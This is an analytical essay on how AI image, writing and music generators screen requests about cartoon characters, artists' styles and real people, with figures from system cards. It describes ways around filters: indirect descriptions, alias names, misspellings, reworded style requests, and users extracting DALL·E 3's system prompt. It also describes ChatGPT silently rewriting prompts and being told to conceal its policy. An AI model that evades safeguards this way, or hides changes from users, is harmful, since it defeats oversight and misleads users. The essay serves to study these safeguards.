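In ChatGPT, the request goes first to the chat model, which decides whether to call the image tool. It can use the whole conversation, including any uploaded pictures and the user's stated purpose, and can recognize Snoopy from a name or description in many languages. But it has to decide before there is a picture, and the user supplies most of its information. It usually can't check, for example, whether someone works for the owners of *Peanuts*. A model that accepts such claims will accept some false ones, but a stricter model will refuse harmless requests, such as the photograph of the real beagle.

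OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives some idea of how much this stage adds. OpenAI replayed thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get forbidden images. With only the later checks running, 4.5% of the cases produced an output that broke OpenAI's policies. Adding the chat model's refusals reduced this to 2.9%, but the system also refused more requests that it should have allowed. On prompts that resembled ordinary use, the refusals made almost no difference (7.1% without them and 6.8% with).

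A blocklist checks only whether the letters in a request match an entry. A request for something "like Snoopy" therefore fails, whatever the user meant by "like". The same entry would stop "a snoopy neighbour peering over the fence", where the word is an ordinary adjective. "Charlie Brown's dog" gets through unless the list also includes Charlie Brown, just as "Tiga" got past the Chinese operator that had blocked "Ultraman". A misspelled name may also get through, but the image model will often fail to draw the character from it unless a chat model corrects the spelling first.

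A *prompt classifier* is a model that checks whether a request breaks the rules. It responds to meaning, so it can connect "Charlie Brown's dog" with Snoopy. It usually produces a score, and the company chooses the score above which the system refuses. A strict setting will catch "a white cartoon beagle who types novels on his roof", but it will probably also catch some requests for beagles from an illustrator's own unpublished picture book.

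Classifiers of this kind are weakest against *indirect prompts*, which describe an entity, on purpose or by accident, without naming it. Testers of DALL·E 3 asked for "red liquid" when they wanted blood, and used suggestive key words to get images of known public figures. OpenAI concluded that input checks alone were not enough. Its engineers found the opposite problem when they built an image filter. They had labelled training images as safe or unsafe according to their prompts, but prompts flagged as unsafe could still produce harmless images. Even a classifier that interpreted every prompt correctly would therefore misjudge some images. For example, it would have no good reason to refuse "a video game plumber", but the model may draw Mario in response.

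*Prompt rewriting* replaces the user's request with an altered one, often without names, before it reaches the generator. In DALL·E 3, ChatGPT removed the names of public figures and described branded objects generically. For example, "Lebron James as a jockey" became "A professional basketball player as a jockey". The Snoopy request might become "a white cartoon beagle with black ears lying on a red doghouse", which contains no protected name but still describes Snoopy. In one of OpenAI's own examples, a synthetic test prompt for Nelson Mandela in a Black Panther suit became a prompt for a respected elderly politician in a Black Panther suit, which removed the real person's name but kept the Marvel character's costume.

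Rewriting can also remove too much. The user who wanted a real beagle might lose the doghouse or the pose on the roof. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* described the method as a stealth moderation system because the user receives a picture and may not notice that the system changed the request.

OpenAI published a rare stage-by-stage breakdown of how its system handles requests for public figures. It ran the finished system on 500 real prompts that it had found likely to produce images of public figures. The chat component refused 33.8%, and the image component, which included the output check, refused another 29.0%. About 0.7% produced a picture of a public figure, and the remaining third or so produced pictures without one, presumably often because ChatGPT had rewritten the prompt.

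### Checks on the picture

An *output classifier* inspects the finished image, sound or text before the user receives it. It can catch a Snoopy that the user didn't ask for, which no check on the prompt can do reliably. If the user asks for a dog "like Snoopy", the classifier can examine the dog the model drew, so the check doesn't depend on interpreting "like".

An image filter can still miss content that is small or off to one side. The nudity filter for DALL·E 3 initially caught only one image in a difficult test set of 64, many of which had a small offensive area in an otherwise harmless picture. OpenAI then cleaned its training data and added training images made by pasting an offensive patch over a fifth of a harmless picture. It also ran the filter on three overlapping parts of each image and used the highest score. With these changes, the filter caught 50 of the 64. For much the same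 reason, a filter that processes the whole picture at once could easily miss Snoopy on a coffee mug at the edge of a kitchen scene.

An output classifier that checks only the image cannot determine whether the user has permission to use a character or what the image is for. A licensed maker of *Peanuts* lunchboxes, a newspaper cartoonist drawing a parody and a seller of unlicensed T-shirts might all receive the same image. The classifier has to treat them alike, so it will be wrong about at least one of them unless the company's rule ignores these differences. It may also mistake an original white cartoon beagle for Snoopy, especially if the beagle is on a red doghouse.

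A company can supply some of the missing information from another source, such as a record of consent. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a video generator that blocked videos of real people unless they had agreed to the use of their likeness through a feature called cameos. The system had no comparable record of whether a user had a licence for a cartoon character.

The same system ran checks on video frames, written scene descriptions and transcripts of the audio. A transcript contains the words but not the voice, so a check on it could catch a character's catchphrase but not an imitation of a singer's voice, which was the issue in Bette Midler's case against Ford.

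### From separate filters to a model that reasons about policy

OpenAI has described its image checks at four points since 2023, and the emphasis has moved from lists and specialised classifiers to general models.

| System | Before generation | After generation |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, October 2023 | Chat refusals, prompt classifiers, blocklists, rewriting | Image classifiers |
| GPT-4o image generation, March 2025 | Chat refusals, text and image classifiers | Classifiers and a reasoning monitor |
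| ChatGPT Images 2.0, April 2026 | Safety classifiers, then the reasoning monitor | Reasoning monitor |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5, September 2026 | Policy checks by a language model, then the reasoning monitor | Reasoning monitor |

The monitor is a vision-language model that OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies. The DALL·E 3 nudity filter instead used a small scoring network that took numbers from CLIP, the encoder described earlier, and it could detect only the category that its training examples illustrated. To make a similar filter recognise a new character, engineers would have to collect examples and train it again. A monitor that already recognises Snoopy might need only an extra line in its written policy, and the policy could include exceptions, such as the 1928 version of Mickey Mouse. This is an inference from the design, since OpenAI doesn't publish the policy or say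 which characters it covers.

The monitor already checked finished images in March 2025. With Images 2.0, according to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026), it also checks all the text and images that go into the generator. This matters for uploaded pictures because a user can attach a drawing of Snoopy and type "put this dog on a red doghouse", which neither a blocklist nor a text classifier would flag. By September 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), the system was analysing the uploaded picture and the prompt together, and OpenAI had also trained the monitor to reason about the prompt's intent.

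Name lists are probably still in use. OpenAI's later descriptions of its image checks leave them out, but the company was still tuning blocklists for Sora 2 in September 2025.

### How much two checks catch together

The Images 2.0 card contains unusually detailed figures. OpenAI ran prompts written to produce forbidden images and obtained 3,112 pictures. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and its consensus was that 685 of them broke the rules. OpenAI then measured how many of the 685 each check would have caught by itself. The image check caught 598, or 87.3%, and the prompt check 529, or 77.2%. At least one of the two caught 658, or 96.1%. The other combinations follow by subtraction:

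| | Prompt check caught it | Prompt check missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image check caught it | 469 | 129 | 598 |
| Image check missed it | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

The company would have let 87 forbidden pictures reach the user with the image check alone, and 156 with the prompt check alone. The prompt check had access only to the request, but it stopped 60 of the 87 pictures that the image check would have missed.

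Two checks help each other most when they fail on different cases. If the failures were independent, so that a miss by one said nothing about the other, the expected number of double misses would be the total multiplied by the two miss rates:

$$685\times\frac{87}{685}\times\frac{156}{685}\approx 20$$

The actual number was 27, so the two checks missed the same cases slightly more often than independent checks would. A gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in twenty, which makes it weak evidence of a shared blind spot. If the checks do share one, it may be pictures that break a rule subtly and come from requests that sound harmless.

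OpenAI repeated the test in thinking mode, where the system reasons about the request and can use tools before it draws. The image check caught 357 of 464 forbidden pictures, and the prompt check caught only 222. Both checks missed 58 of the pictures, close to the 56 expected if they failed independently, so there is almost no sign here that they tend to miss the same pictures.

In both thinking and standard mode, fewer than 1% of all pictures were forbidden and undetected, although the checks missed 12.5% of the forbidden pictures in thinking mode and only 3.9% in standard mode. Thinking mode produced fewer forbidden pictures (6.7% of its pictures, compared with 22.0%) because OpenAI had trained the model to turn a forbidden request into a permissible picture. That training had probably dealt with the blatant requests before the checks ran, leaving the harder ones. A late check's detection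 rate therefore depends heavily on what the earlier stages let through, and comparing it across systems with different earlier stages is misleading.

The figures also don't measure false alarms. The test contained no harmless requests, so a check that blocked every image would score 100%. The list of 685 also depends on the grader. If the grader and the monitor are similar models, an image that both miss won't appear among the failures, and the true detection rate will be lower than 96.1%.

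The test covered all the safety categories that OpenAI tracks, such as violence and sexual content, and the company gives no separate figure for characters or artists. Results for gore may not carry over to characters, because a model can recognise a character only if it has already learned about that particular one. Both checks will have learned about Snoopy, so if the user describes him without naming him, the image check has a good chance of catching what the prompt check missed. A character from a little-known regional comic could be unfamiliar to both, and then the image check would add very little.

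The September card for Images 2.5 reports results for nine policy areas, none of which is specifically for characters or artists. Real people appear only in a miscellaneous group, which includes fabricated or compromising depictions of them. The checks failed to stop a forbidden image for 1.09% of all adversarial prompts, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0 on the same prompts, a difference that OpenAI says was not statistically significant.

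### What other providers publish

Google describes its checks in several places, and the descriptions don't fully match how its products behave. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), lists "safety filtering" last among its safeguards and doesn't explain it. The policies listed there cover matters such as child abuse, hate speech and dangerous medical advice, but don't mention characters or copyright. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* says the company designed its systems to limit the chance of replicating existing content, but doesn't explain how.

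Yet Google evidently does have a check for characters. Disney sent the company a cease-and-desist letter in December 2025. By February 2026, according to Android Authority, Gemini was refusing both explicit and subtle requests for Disney material, citing "concerns from third-party content providers". ARY News' *Google blocks Disney-related prompts on Gemini and Nano Banana tools* describes a test in which CNET asked for a happy cartoon mouse with big yellow shoes and red shorts with two white buttons. The prompt didn't mention Mickey, but Gemini gave the same refusal. A list of blocked names could not have caught this prompt, so either a prompt classifier recognised the description or an output check recognised the mouse.

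The block was incomplete. WDWNT's *Google Gemini Blocking Disney-Related Generative Content, But Testing Proves Otherwise* reports refusals for Elsa, Bambi, Darth Vader and others, but also varied results and no flat ban on Disney characters. A few manual trials by news sites cannot give an error rate, and Google may have changed the filter between trials.

Adobe puts its main safeguard earlier, in the training data. It trained its own Firefly image models on licensed pictures from Adobe Stock and out-of-copyright work, which should include fewer studio characters. But a model trained only on openly licensed photographs can still draw Spider-Man. The safeguard also doesn't cover the models from Google, OpenAI and other companies that Adobe offers inside Firefly.

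Midjourney says it relies on notices from copyright owners, according to Bloomberg Law. Unlike the safeguards in the Snoopy example, a notice arrives after the system has delivered the picture, and only if the owner finds it.

Developers who release a model's weights for anyone to download have even less control. Stable Diffusion came with an output filter for nudity, but anyone who ran the model on their own computer could switch the filter off.

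Companies seldom explain why they publish so little about characters, but some reasons are easy to guess. If users had a list of blocked names, they would know which ones to avoid, and a published threshold would help them write a description that falls just below it. Litigation probably matters too. A figure for how often Snoopy gets through would be useful to anyone suing over Snoopy, and a detailed account of how well a filter recognises characters could weaken a company's claim in court that it cannot police its users. The rules may also change too quickly to document, since a lawyer's letter or a new licence can alter them within weeks.

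### What refusals and error codes reveal

The way a request fails can help outsiders tell which check stopped it. Google Cloud documents these signals for Gemini's image models. If a filter rejects the prompt, the response contains a reason for the block. If a filter rejects the picture, the response ends with a code such as IMAGE_SAFETY. If the model declines, it usually explains why in ordinary text, and the response ends with STOP, the same code as a normal answer. A researcher who counted only the filter codes would miss these cases and underestimate the *refusal rate*, the share of requests for which the system returns no image because of a guardrail.

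Google also uses numbers to identify the category, and sometimes the stage. For a celebrity, one number means that the prompt triggered the filter and another that the image did. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, the developer mkcoder reported that Google's image model had rejected a request for a close-up of "John Smith's determined face". According to the error message, the system had filtered out all the images, which suggests that it had drawn some. But the message came with the number 29310472, which Google's table defines as a celebrity in the prompt. Most likely, a very common name matched somebody famous, but the developer could not have worked this out from the message alone.

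The codes are less informative about characters. Google's table for Gemini images has no category for them. For its Veo video model, Google Cloud lists "Third-party content", which resembles the wording of the Disney refusals, but describes it only as guardrails related to third-party content. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, lists "recitation" as another reason image generation may stop. For text, Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* defines recitation as content that potentially violates copyright. The term suggests a search for close copies of existing works, which might miss Snoopy drawn in a new pose.

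OpenAI gives developers less information in at least some cases. *API Issue*, a complaint on its developer forum about the 2026 image model, describes a request for six pictures that returned none, with a message that the safety system had rejected it. The developer adds that similar requests succeed in ChatGPT, perhaps because the chat model rewrites them first. At other times the service returned fewer pictures than requested and didn't explain why. Google, by contrast, tells Veo users that if they receive fewer videos than they requested, a filter blocked some of them. Partial results make refusals harder to count, because the output check has intervened even though the user received something.

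Companies that resell several providers' models may know no more about rejections than their customers do. Scenario's *Content Policy & Copyright* tells users that the company cannot see why a provider rejected a particular prompt, and that some rejections appear only as a silent failure with no output. A Scenario user who requests a beagle and receives no image cannot tell whether the name, the description or the finished image caused the problem, or whether the service simply broke down.

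## Where do companies draw the line on artistic style?

Copyright doesn't protect an artist's style, so a company that refuses to imitate one sets its own rule about where to draw the line. OpenAI, for example, has used two different tests: how long ago the artist worked and whether the artist is still alive.

### The hundred-year rule

When OpenAI added DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT in October 2023, ChatGPT wrote the image prompts by following a long list of instructions, which users soon got it to print. *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation*, in The Decoder, published the list in full and noted that OpenAI had not officially confirmed it, but that different accounts received identical text. Willison (2023), in *Now add a walrus*, extracted the list independently. He thought it very unlikely that ChatGPT had invented it, because language models are good at repeating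 text they have just received.

The list barred ChatGPT from imitating artists whose last work was made within the past 100 years, and gave Picasso and Frida Kahlo as examples. ChatGPT could name older artists, such as Van Gogh and Klimt. It had to replace a barred artist's name with three adjectives for key aspects of the style, an associated movement or era, and the artist's main medium. If the user asked, it had to say that it couldn't reference the artist, without mentioning the policy.

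If a user asked for "three women by a window, in the style of Picasso", ChatGPT might have sent DALL·E 3 a request for "an angular, fragmented, flattened oil painting of three women by a window, in the Cubist style". Those words describe the paintings of Georges Braque and Juan Gris about as well as Picasso's. They also leave out the gaunt blue figures Picasso painted in his early twenties and the heavy classical women he painted around forty, so a user who had either in mind would get a Cubist picture instead. The new request mostly describes Cubism, which the Illinois court in the Bortin case said any painter could use.

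Replacing an artist's name with a description does not always remove the artist's style. For Kahlo, ChatGPT might have written "a vivid, symbolic, dreamlike self-portrait in oil, Mexican, 1940s". Very few other famous painters fit that description, and a model that draws Mario for "a video game plumber" will probably draw something close to a Kahlo. The method therefore works best for artists from movements with many similar painters and worst for those with a unique style, who arguably have the most to lose from imitation.

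Another instruction in the same list required ChatGPT to replace the name of "any creative professional or studio" with a description of the style, or to delete the name if it didn't recognize the person or studio. Taken literally, this contradicts the permission to name Van Gogh, who was a creative professional. It also barred studio names, which OpenAI later allowed.

### Living artists and Studio Ghibli

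In March 2025, OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT with an image generator built into its GPT-4o model. Users could upload a photograph and ask for the same scene in another style, and within two days social media was full of family photos redrawn to look like stills from the films of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind *My Neighbor Totoro* and *Spirited Away*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, changed his own profile picture to a portrait in the same style.

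Jackson (2025) reported in *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend* that OpenAI's safety document for its new image generator described refusing requests for the style of a living artist. The headline overstates what happened. Jackson notes that OpenAI had already said the same about DALL·E 3 in 2023, and the company still allowed studio styles so that users could make fan work, blocking only artists' names, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*. ChatGPT did refuse some Ghibli requests on copyright grounds, apparently against OpenAI's intention.

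The two rules give different results for the same names. The living-artist column below follows the wording Jackson reports and the exception for studios. The last column uses the usual European copyright term of 70 years after the author's death.

| Name in the request | Hundred-year rule, October 2023 | Living-artist rule, March 2025 | European copyright in the works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent van Gogh (died 1890) | Allowed | Allowed | Expired |
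| Claude Monet (died 1926) | Replaced | Allowed | Expired |
| Pablo Picasso (died 1973) | Replaced | Allowed | Until the end of 2043 |
| Hayao Miyazaki (living) | Replaced | Refused | In force |
| Studio Ghibli | Replaced | Allowed | In force |

Neither rule follows copyright. The hundred-year rule barred Monet's style decades after his paintings had entered the public domain, because he kept painting almost until his death. The living-artist rule allows Picasso's style even though his estate still controls the rights to his paintings. The living-artist rule makes more sense as protection for people who can still lose commissions to a machine.

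The policies in the last two rows are the hardest to defend together. Miyazaki co-founded Studio Ghibli and wrote and directed both *Totoro* and *Spirited Away*. A user who asks for his style gets a refusal, but can type "Studio Ghibli" instead and receive much the same picture. The studio's look isn't entirely his, since its background painters contributed a great deal and Isao Takahata, who died in 2018, made *The Tale of the Princess Kaguya* there in loose brush lines that look nothing like *Totoro*. But the pictures that spread in March 2025 looked like Miyazaki's films, not Takahata's. The distinction between artist and studio is easier to apply to Disney, whose look comes from generations of animators. OpenAI could test the distinction for any studio by generating one set of pictures from the studio's name and another from its leading artist's name, then asking people to tell the two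 sets apart. If they can't, refusing the artist's name doesn't protect the artist's style as long as the studio's name is allowed.

OpenAI's stated reason was user freedom. The Decoder quotes Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behaviour at OpenAI, as saying that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. That supports having fewer rules in general, but it doesn't explain why a living illustrator should get protection that a studio doesn't. Jang did not discuss copyright. The argument from fan work is better, since fans have drawn Ghibli characters for decades and the studios they admire have mostly tolerated it. But a fan makes a few drawings by hand for friends, while OpenAI sells subscriptions to a system that makes millions of images.

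Jackson cites several protests, including an October 2024 statement with more than 47,500 signatures that condemned the unlicensed use of creative work for training. Its signatories would presumably object even if ChatGPT refused every prompt that named an artist. Jackson also quotes Miyazaki's 2016 remark that he "would never wish to incorporate this technology" into his work. Miyazaki was reacting to a demonstration of a computer-animated creature that dragged itself along by its head, years before people could turn photographs into Ghibli-style images, so the remark is weak evidence of his views on such images.

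Ghibli has little legal recourse over the holiday photographs. The film poster in the Steinberg case copied buildings and layout as well as style. A converted family snapshot takes its people, poses and composition from the user's photograph, and almost nothing from Ghibli except the style.

The refusal for living artists is also easy to get around. In *GPT 4o image generation Hitting the "content policies" restrictions on literally EVERYTHING*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a subscriber complained that ChatGPT had rejected a street scene in the style of Alex Webb, a living photographer. Another user explained the rule and suggested describing the style instead, with colour-rich, layered composition, deep shadows, people at different depths and "photojournalistic style". This is the same substitution as in DALL·E 3, except that the user now has to write the description. That may be fairer to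 the user, who at least learns that a rule exists, but the result for Webb is probably about the same.

By late 2026, the main providers had not published enough about how their checks treat artists for a living illustrator to know whether a request naming them would succeed. In practice, ChatGPT was still imitating at least one publication's style.

### Signatures on New Yorker cartoons

In October 2026, Andrew Deck reported in Nieman Lab, a journalism publication, that ChatGPT had been adding real cartoonists' signatures to pictures in the style of *The New Yorker*. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Caught Putting Signatures of Real Cartoonists on AI-Generated Comics*, retells the case that drew the most attention, in which a fan used ChatGPT to make a tribute cartoon of Dolly Parton and Tim Curry going to heaven together. It went viral with "BLOPER" in the corner, the signature of the *New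 Yorker* cartoonist Brendan Loper, and his friends and family began asking whether he had drawn it. Someone had warned him in May about another such picture.

Other pictures carried the signatures of Harry Bliss, Emily Flake, Joe Dator and several other artists at the magazine. According to *Az OpenAI egyszerűen nem találja a választ a ChatGPT plagizálására*, on the Hungarian site PCWPlus, Nieman Lab documented the problem for more than a dozen professional cartoonists and reproduced it in its own tests. A single doctored picture therefore can't explain the reports, but these cases don't show how often an ordinary request produces a signature.

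The likely cause is the same as for the video game plumber. Almost every published *New Yorker* cartoon has a signature near the bottom, so a model trained on them learns to include one. It has to draw a particular signature, and the typical ones belong to frequent contributors. A cartoonist draws each joke differently but signs nearly the same way every time, which makes the signature easier to learn than anything else in the picture. Early versions of Stable Diffusion reproduced Getty's watermark for similar reasons.

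A rule about artists' names in prompts cannot stop a model from signing a fake New Yorker cartoon with a real artist's name, because the user need only name the magazine. After the picture is made, a program that reads text in images could compare a signature like "BLOPER" with a list of working cartoonists, or simply remove whatever is in the corner. That would fix the false credit, but the picture would still be an imitation. TechSpot's *ChatGPT keeps signing fake New Yorker cartoons with real artists' names* (2026) reports that the pictures also resembled published cartoons in content, which is closer than style to what copyright protects.

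The signature does a separate harm. Loper told Nieman Lab that he had known AI companies were using his work for training, but that "my name is my name". The Daily Cartoonist's *AI Now Scraping Signatures As Well As Cartoonists’ Styles* (2026) quotes Deck's point that cartoons circulate online without the page they came from. The signature is therefore often the only way for a reader to tell who drew one. A false signature can get an artist blamed for a bad joke, or for an opinion they don't hold.

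### Can software tell an artist from a genre?

A company that wanted to protect styles as well as names would need a way to measure how closely a picture resembles an artist's work. Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) built one, Contrastive Style Descriptors (CSD), in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*. They defined style as whatever global features people identify with an artist or movement.

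The team first searched the captions of 12 million web images for the names of artists, movements and media. After removing duplicates and tags too common to be useful, such as "picture", they had 511,921 images with 3,840 tags. They then trained a network to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that the lists were closer together for images that shared a tag and further apart for images that didn't. They also trained it to treat flipped, rotated and resized copies of a picture as alike. Most image networks also learn to ignore blur and changes of colour, but the team didn't train theirs to do this because those changes alter the style.

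To score a new picture $y$ against an artist $a$, the program averages the numbers $f(x_i)$ for $n$ of the artist's works and multiplies the result, entry by entry, with the numbers for $y$:

$$p_a=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i),\qquad \text{score}(y,a)=f(y)\cdot p_a$$

After looking through pictures for 96 artists, the team suggested that a score below 0.5 means the style is absent and one above 0.8 strongly indicates that it is present. The fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski scored low in Stable Diffusion 2.1. Only after calculating his score did the team learn of a report that the developer had left his work out of the training data, which is encouraging. However, Stable Diffusion 2 also used a new text encoder, which could have weakened the connection between his name and his pictures even if they had stayed in the data.

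The main test used 80,096 artworks by 1,119 artists from the website WikiArt. For each of about 16,000 of them, the program looked for the most similar picture among the other 64,000. It found one by the same artist 64.6% of the time, compared with 59.4% for CLIP, the encoder it started from, and about 0.1% for a random guess. Most errors were between artists in the same movement. The program regularly confused the Impressionists Monet, Alfred Sisley and Gustave Loiseau with one another, and Picasso with Braque. The DALL·E 3 substitution has the same problem with Cubists.

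The team showed 30 people without art training a picture and four possible matches, one by the same artist. The participants scored lower than all but one of the programs in the comparison. A check based on CSD could therefore flag a resemblance that most buyers wouldn't notice.

CSD found far fewer matches when the pictures came from a model. For "a painting in the style of" a named artist, the nearest training image carried that artist's name 24.5% of the time. When the prompt also specified the subject, the figure fell to 10.8% for a woman, 6.4% for a house and 4.9% for a dog. Much of what an artist's name adds to a picture is therefore probably the artist's usual subject matter. The paper contradicts itself on longer prompts. Its conclusion says complex prompts lead to more style copying, but its figures show only 5.7% for prompts written by real users, and elsewhere it says visible copying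 occurs mostly with short prompts.

Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models* that a style is a set of elements that recur across many works, so it should be identified from a portfolio rather than a single picture. They collected about 91,000 paintings by 372 artists from WikiArt and trained a small network, DeepMatch, to identify the artist of each. It was right for 72.8% of paintings it had not seen. They then combined its results across each portfolio, accepting an artist only if DeepMatch attributed at least half of the paintings to that artist. This identified 89.3% of the artists. The failures included Palma il Giovane, whose work closely resembles that of other Italian Renaissance painters.

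DeepMatch's output doesn't show how it reached a decision, so the team also built TagMatch, which a lawyer could show to a jury. TagMatch labels each painting with terms from a list of 260, such as "boats" or "simple colors", and looks for combinations that recur in one artist's work but rarely appear in anyone else's. Its top guess was the right artist 61.6% of the time, and its top five guesses included the right artist 82.5% of the time.

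Some of its signatures are surprisingly ordinary. For Loiseau it found "landscape, simple colors, impressionistic", a combination it found in no other artist's work. That uniqueness probably comes from the labelling. CSD kept confusing Loiseau with Monet and Sisley, and it is hard to believe that neither of them painted simple Impressionist landscapes. When the team asked people whether a label fitted a painting, all three judges gave the same answer in only 51% of cases. If three such plain terms could single out a painter, that would be a problem for the DALL·E 3 substitution, which also ends in a few adjectives and a movement.

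So software can distinguish most well-documented painters from their genre when it has a whole portfolio, but it does noticeably worse with single pictures. Part of the success with portfolios comes from subject matter rather than style, as "boats" suggests. A company checks one picture at a time, and the living illustrators it might want to protect often have fewer catalogued works than the painters on WikiArt. *DiffSim* (2024) compares pictures using a ready-made diffusion model without extra training on artists' names, so artist labels aren't built into the measure, but someone still has to choose the level of similarity that counts as too close.

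Moayeri and colleagues also asked three image models for works by each of the 372 artists, using the titles of real paintings. On average, DeepMatch recognised the intended artist for only 20.2% of the artists. The models were two early versions of Stable Diffusion and a relative called OpenJourney, so the figure is weak evidence about the generators of 2026. It also depends on the voting rule, which would count an illustrator as not copied even if 40% of the pictures made in her name were recognisably in her style. She would probably consider that copying. Sixteen artists had very high recognition rates. Most of those the team names are famous and dead, but Cindy Sherman and the Polish painter Jacek Yerka are alive.

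### Imitating writers

Language models have imitated living people's styles more readily than OpenAI's image generators have. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) prompted GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for passages in the style of 50 award-winning authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, and obtained a passage from every model for every author. They also mention that some developers block requests for text "in the style of" particular authors, and that rewording the request can get past the block.

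The models competed with 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. Both received the same 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the author's voice, and an outline of a passage to write in up to 450 words. The judges were the same 28 writers, who never saw their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. They compared a human and a machine version without knowing which was which, and chose either the better written one or, when given an original passage for comparison, the one closer to the author's style.

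The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using everything that author had published. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained it to turn the summary back into the excerpt. They left out the passages that the human writers had imitated.

The paper reports its results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. An odds ratio of 8.16 sounds as if readers chose the machine eight times as often. But it compares the odds of choosing the machine with the odds of choosing the human, and these are mirror images of each other. If readers choose the machine with probability $p$, then

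$$\text{OR}=\frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

so 8.16 corresponds to choosing the machine 74% of the time, which is also the rate the paper gives. The rates for the prompted models below come from the same conversion.

| How often readers chose the machine | Style, expert readers | Style, general readers | Quality, expert readers | Quality, general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
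| Prompted models | 29% | 51% | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 74% | 80% | 58% | 70% |

Prompting alone produced imitations that experts usually rejected and that general readers could not distinguish in style from human writing. Both groups favored the imitations produced after fine-tuning, which cost a median of $81 per author. The passages didn't copy sentences from the books, so they imitated style in a way that copyright doesn't restrict. The fine-tuning ran on OpenAI's service and used prompts that named the living author whose "style and voice" the model should emulate. ChatGPT's image generator would have refused a similar request for a living painter.

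The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Readers preferred the fine-tuned model's writing to a creative writing student's imitation of Atwood, not to Atwood's own writing, and the student had 20 excerpts to work from while the model had all her books. The researchers also compared only one passage from each fine-tuned model with three human ones, so the result for any one author depends heavily on whether that passage happened to be good. General readers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict, which makes their verdicts on style hard to interpret. Still, 29 of the 30 fine-tuned models won more than half of their style comparisons, which a few lucky passages wouldn't explain.

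Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the law could allow developers to train general models on copyrighted books if they prevented the models from imitating individual authors, with an exception for parody. Such a rule would require a way to distinguish Atwood's style from that of literary fiction in general. In their study, even expert readers who had the author's text in front of them agreed only moderately about which of two passages was closer to the author's style.

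### Musicians' names

Suno and Udio, the best-known music generators, launched with filters for musicians' names. Suno rejected prompts that named an artist, while Udio replaced the name with tags for genre and mood, much as ChatGPT did with Picasso. When the three major record companies sued both services in June 2024, they listed prompts that described a hit by its decade, genre, subject and type of singer, and alleged that the results closely resembled the original recordings.

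Some of those lawsuits ended in licences. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with Udio and Suno the following month. The announcements described new licensed products for 2026 that musicians could choose to join. Under Warner's agreement with Suno, artists would control whether users could make music with their names, voices and compositions. The service would then pay to offer names it had blocked, and the same request could succeed for a singer who opted in and fail for another on the same label who had not.

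The agreements don't bind musicians who stay out, as the November 2026 complaint against Suno by The Chicks and others shows. They also don't change what happens when the user leaves out the artist's name. A request for "a late-1990s country trio with fiddle, banjo and close harmonies" describes a kind of band anyone may form, but most listeners would think of The Chicks.

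## How is the line drawn for real people?

The line is harder to draw for real people than for characters. Nintendo can stop other companies from selling characters that look like Mario, but a celebrity may look or sound like other people and share a name with thousands. Consent is also less stable, because a person may agree to a picture and later regret it, while a studio usually licenses a character for a fixed term. And some work needs a particular person whether or not that person agrees, such as a cartoon about a finance minister's tax plan, which would make no sense with an invented minister.

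A rule for real people has to address accidental resemblance, consent, and the satire and reporting that don't need consent. OpenAI has published several very different versions of its rule since 2023.

### Replacing a president with a politician

The instructions that users extracted from ChatGPT in October 2023 barred it from creating images of politicians or other public figures. The copy that Willison published also required it to replace any reference to a specific person, even a hint, with a generic description that revealed only gender and physique. ChatGPT had to do this silently, even if the user asked it not to change the prompt. The rule also covered misspelled names, such as "Barake Obema", and people ChatGPT could not identify.

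Titles needed the same treatment. A president or prime minister became a "politician", a king or queen a "public figure", and the Pope a "religious figure". Fewer than fifty men have been president of the United States, and most photographs with a caption like "the president of the United States waving from a helicopter" show a recent one, so the title identifies him almost as well as his name would. Changing the caption to "a politician waving from a helicopter" means it could describe any politician.

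The examples in OpenAI's DALL·E 3 card show that after a name is removed, the rest of the prompt may still identify the person, so the model could still produce a real person, as with "a famous pop-star". In one example, "Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii", playing a ukulele in a floral shirt, became "a political leader" doing the same, and nothing else in the prompt points to Kim. LeBron James became a "professional basketball player", which describes a smaller group, and James is one of its most photographed members. Nelson Mandela became a "well-respected elderly black politician", which gives his age, race and reputation, although the extracted instructions told ChatGPT to leave out all three.

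If ChatGPT had rewritten the request more strictly, keeping only Mandela's gender and build, DALL·E 3 would have drawn a slim man in a superhero suit. Even the looser rewrite spoils satire, because a joke about Kim on holiday loses most of its humor when the picture shows an unknown leader instead.

The rule had little effect on pictures of people who share a celebrity's name. If a user asked for a portrait of a friend called Michael Jordan, ChatGPT removed the name, but the name would not have helped the model depict the friend anyway. The instructions also exempted names that would appear only as writing in the picture, so the user could still request a birthday cake with the friend's name on it. A blocklist that refused every prompt containing "Michael Jordan" would have prevented both pictures.

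### Two tests with 500 prompts

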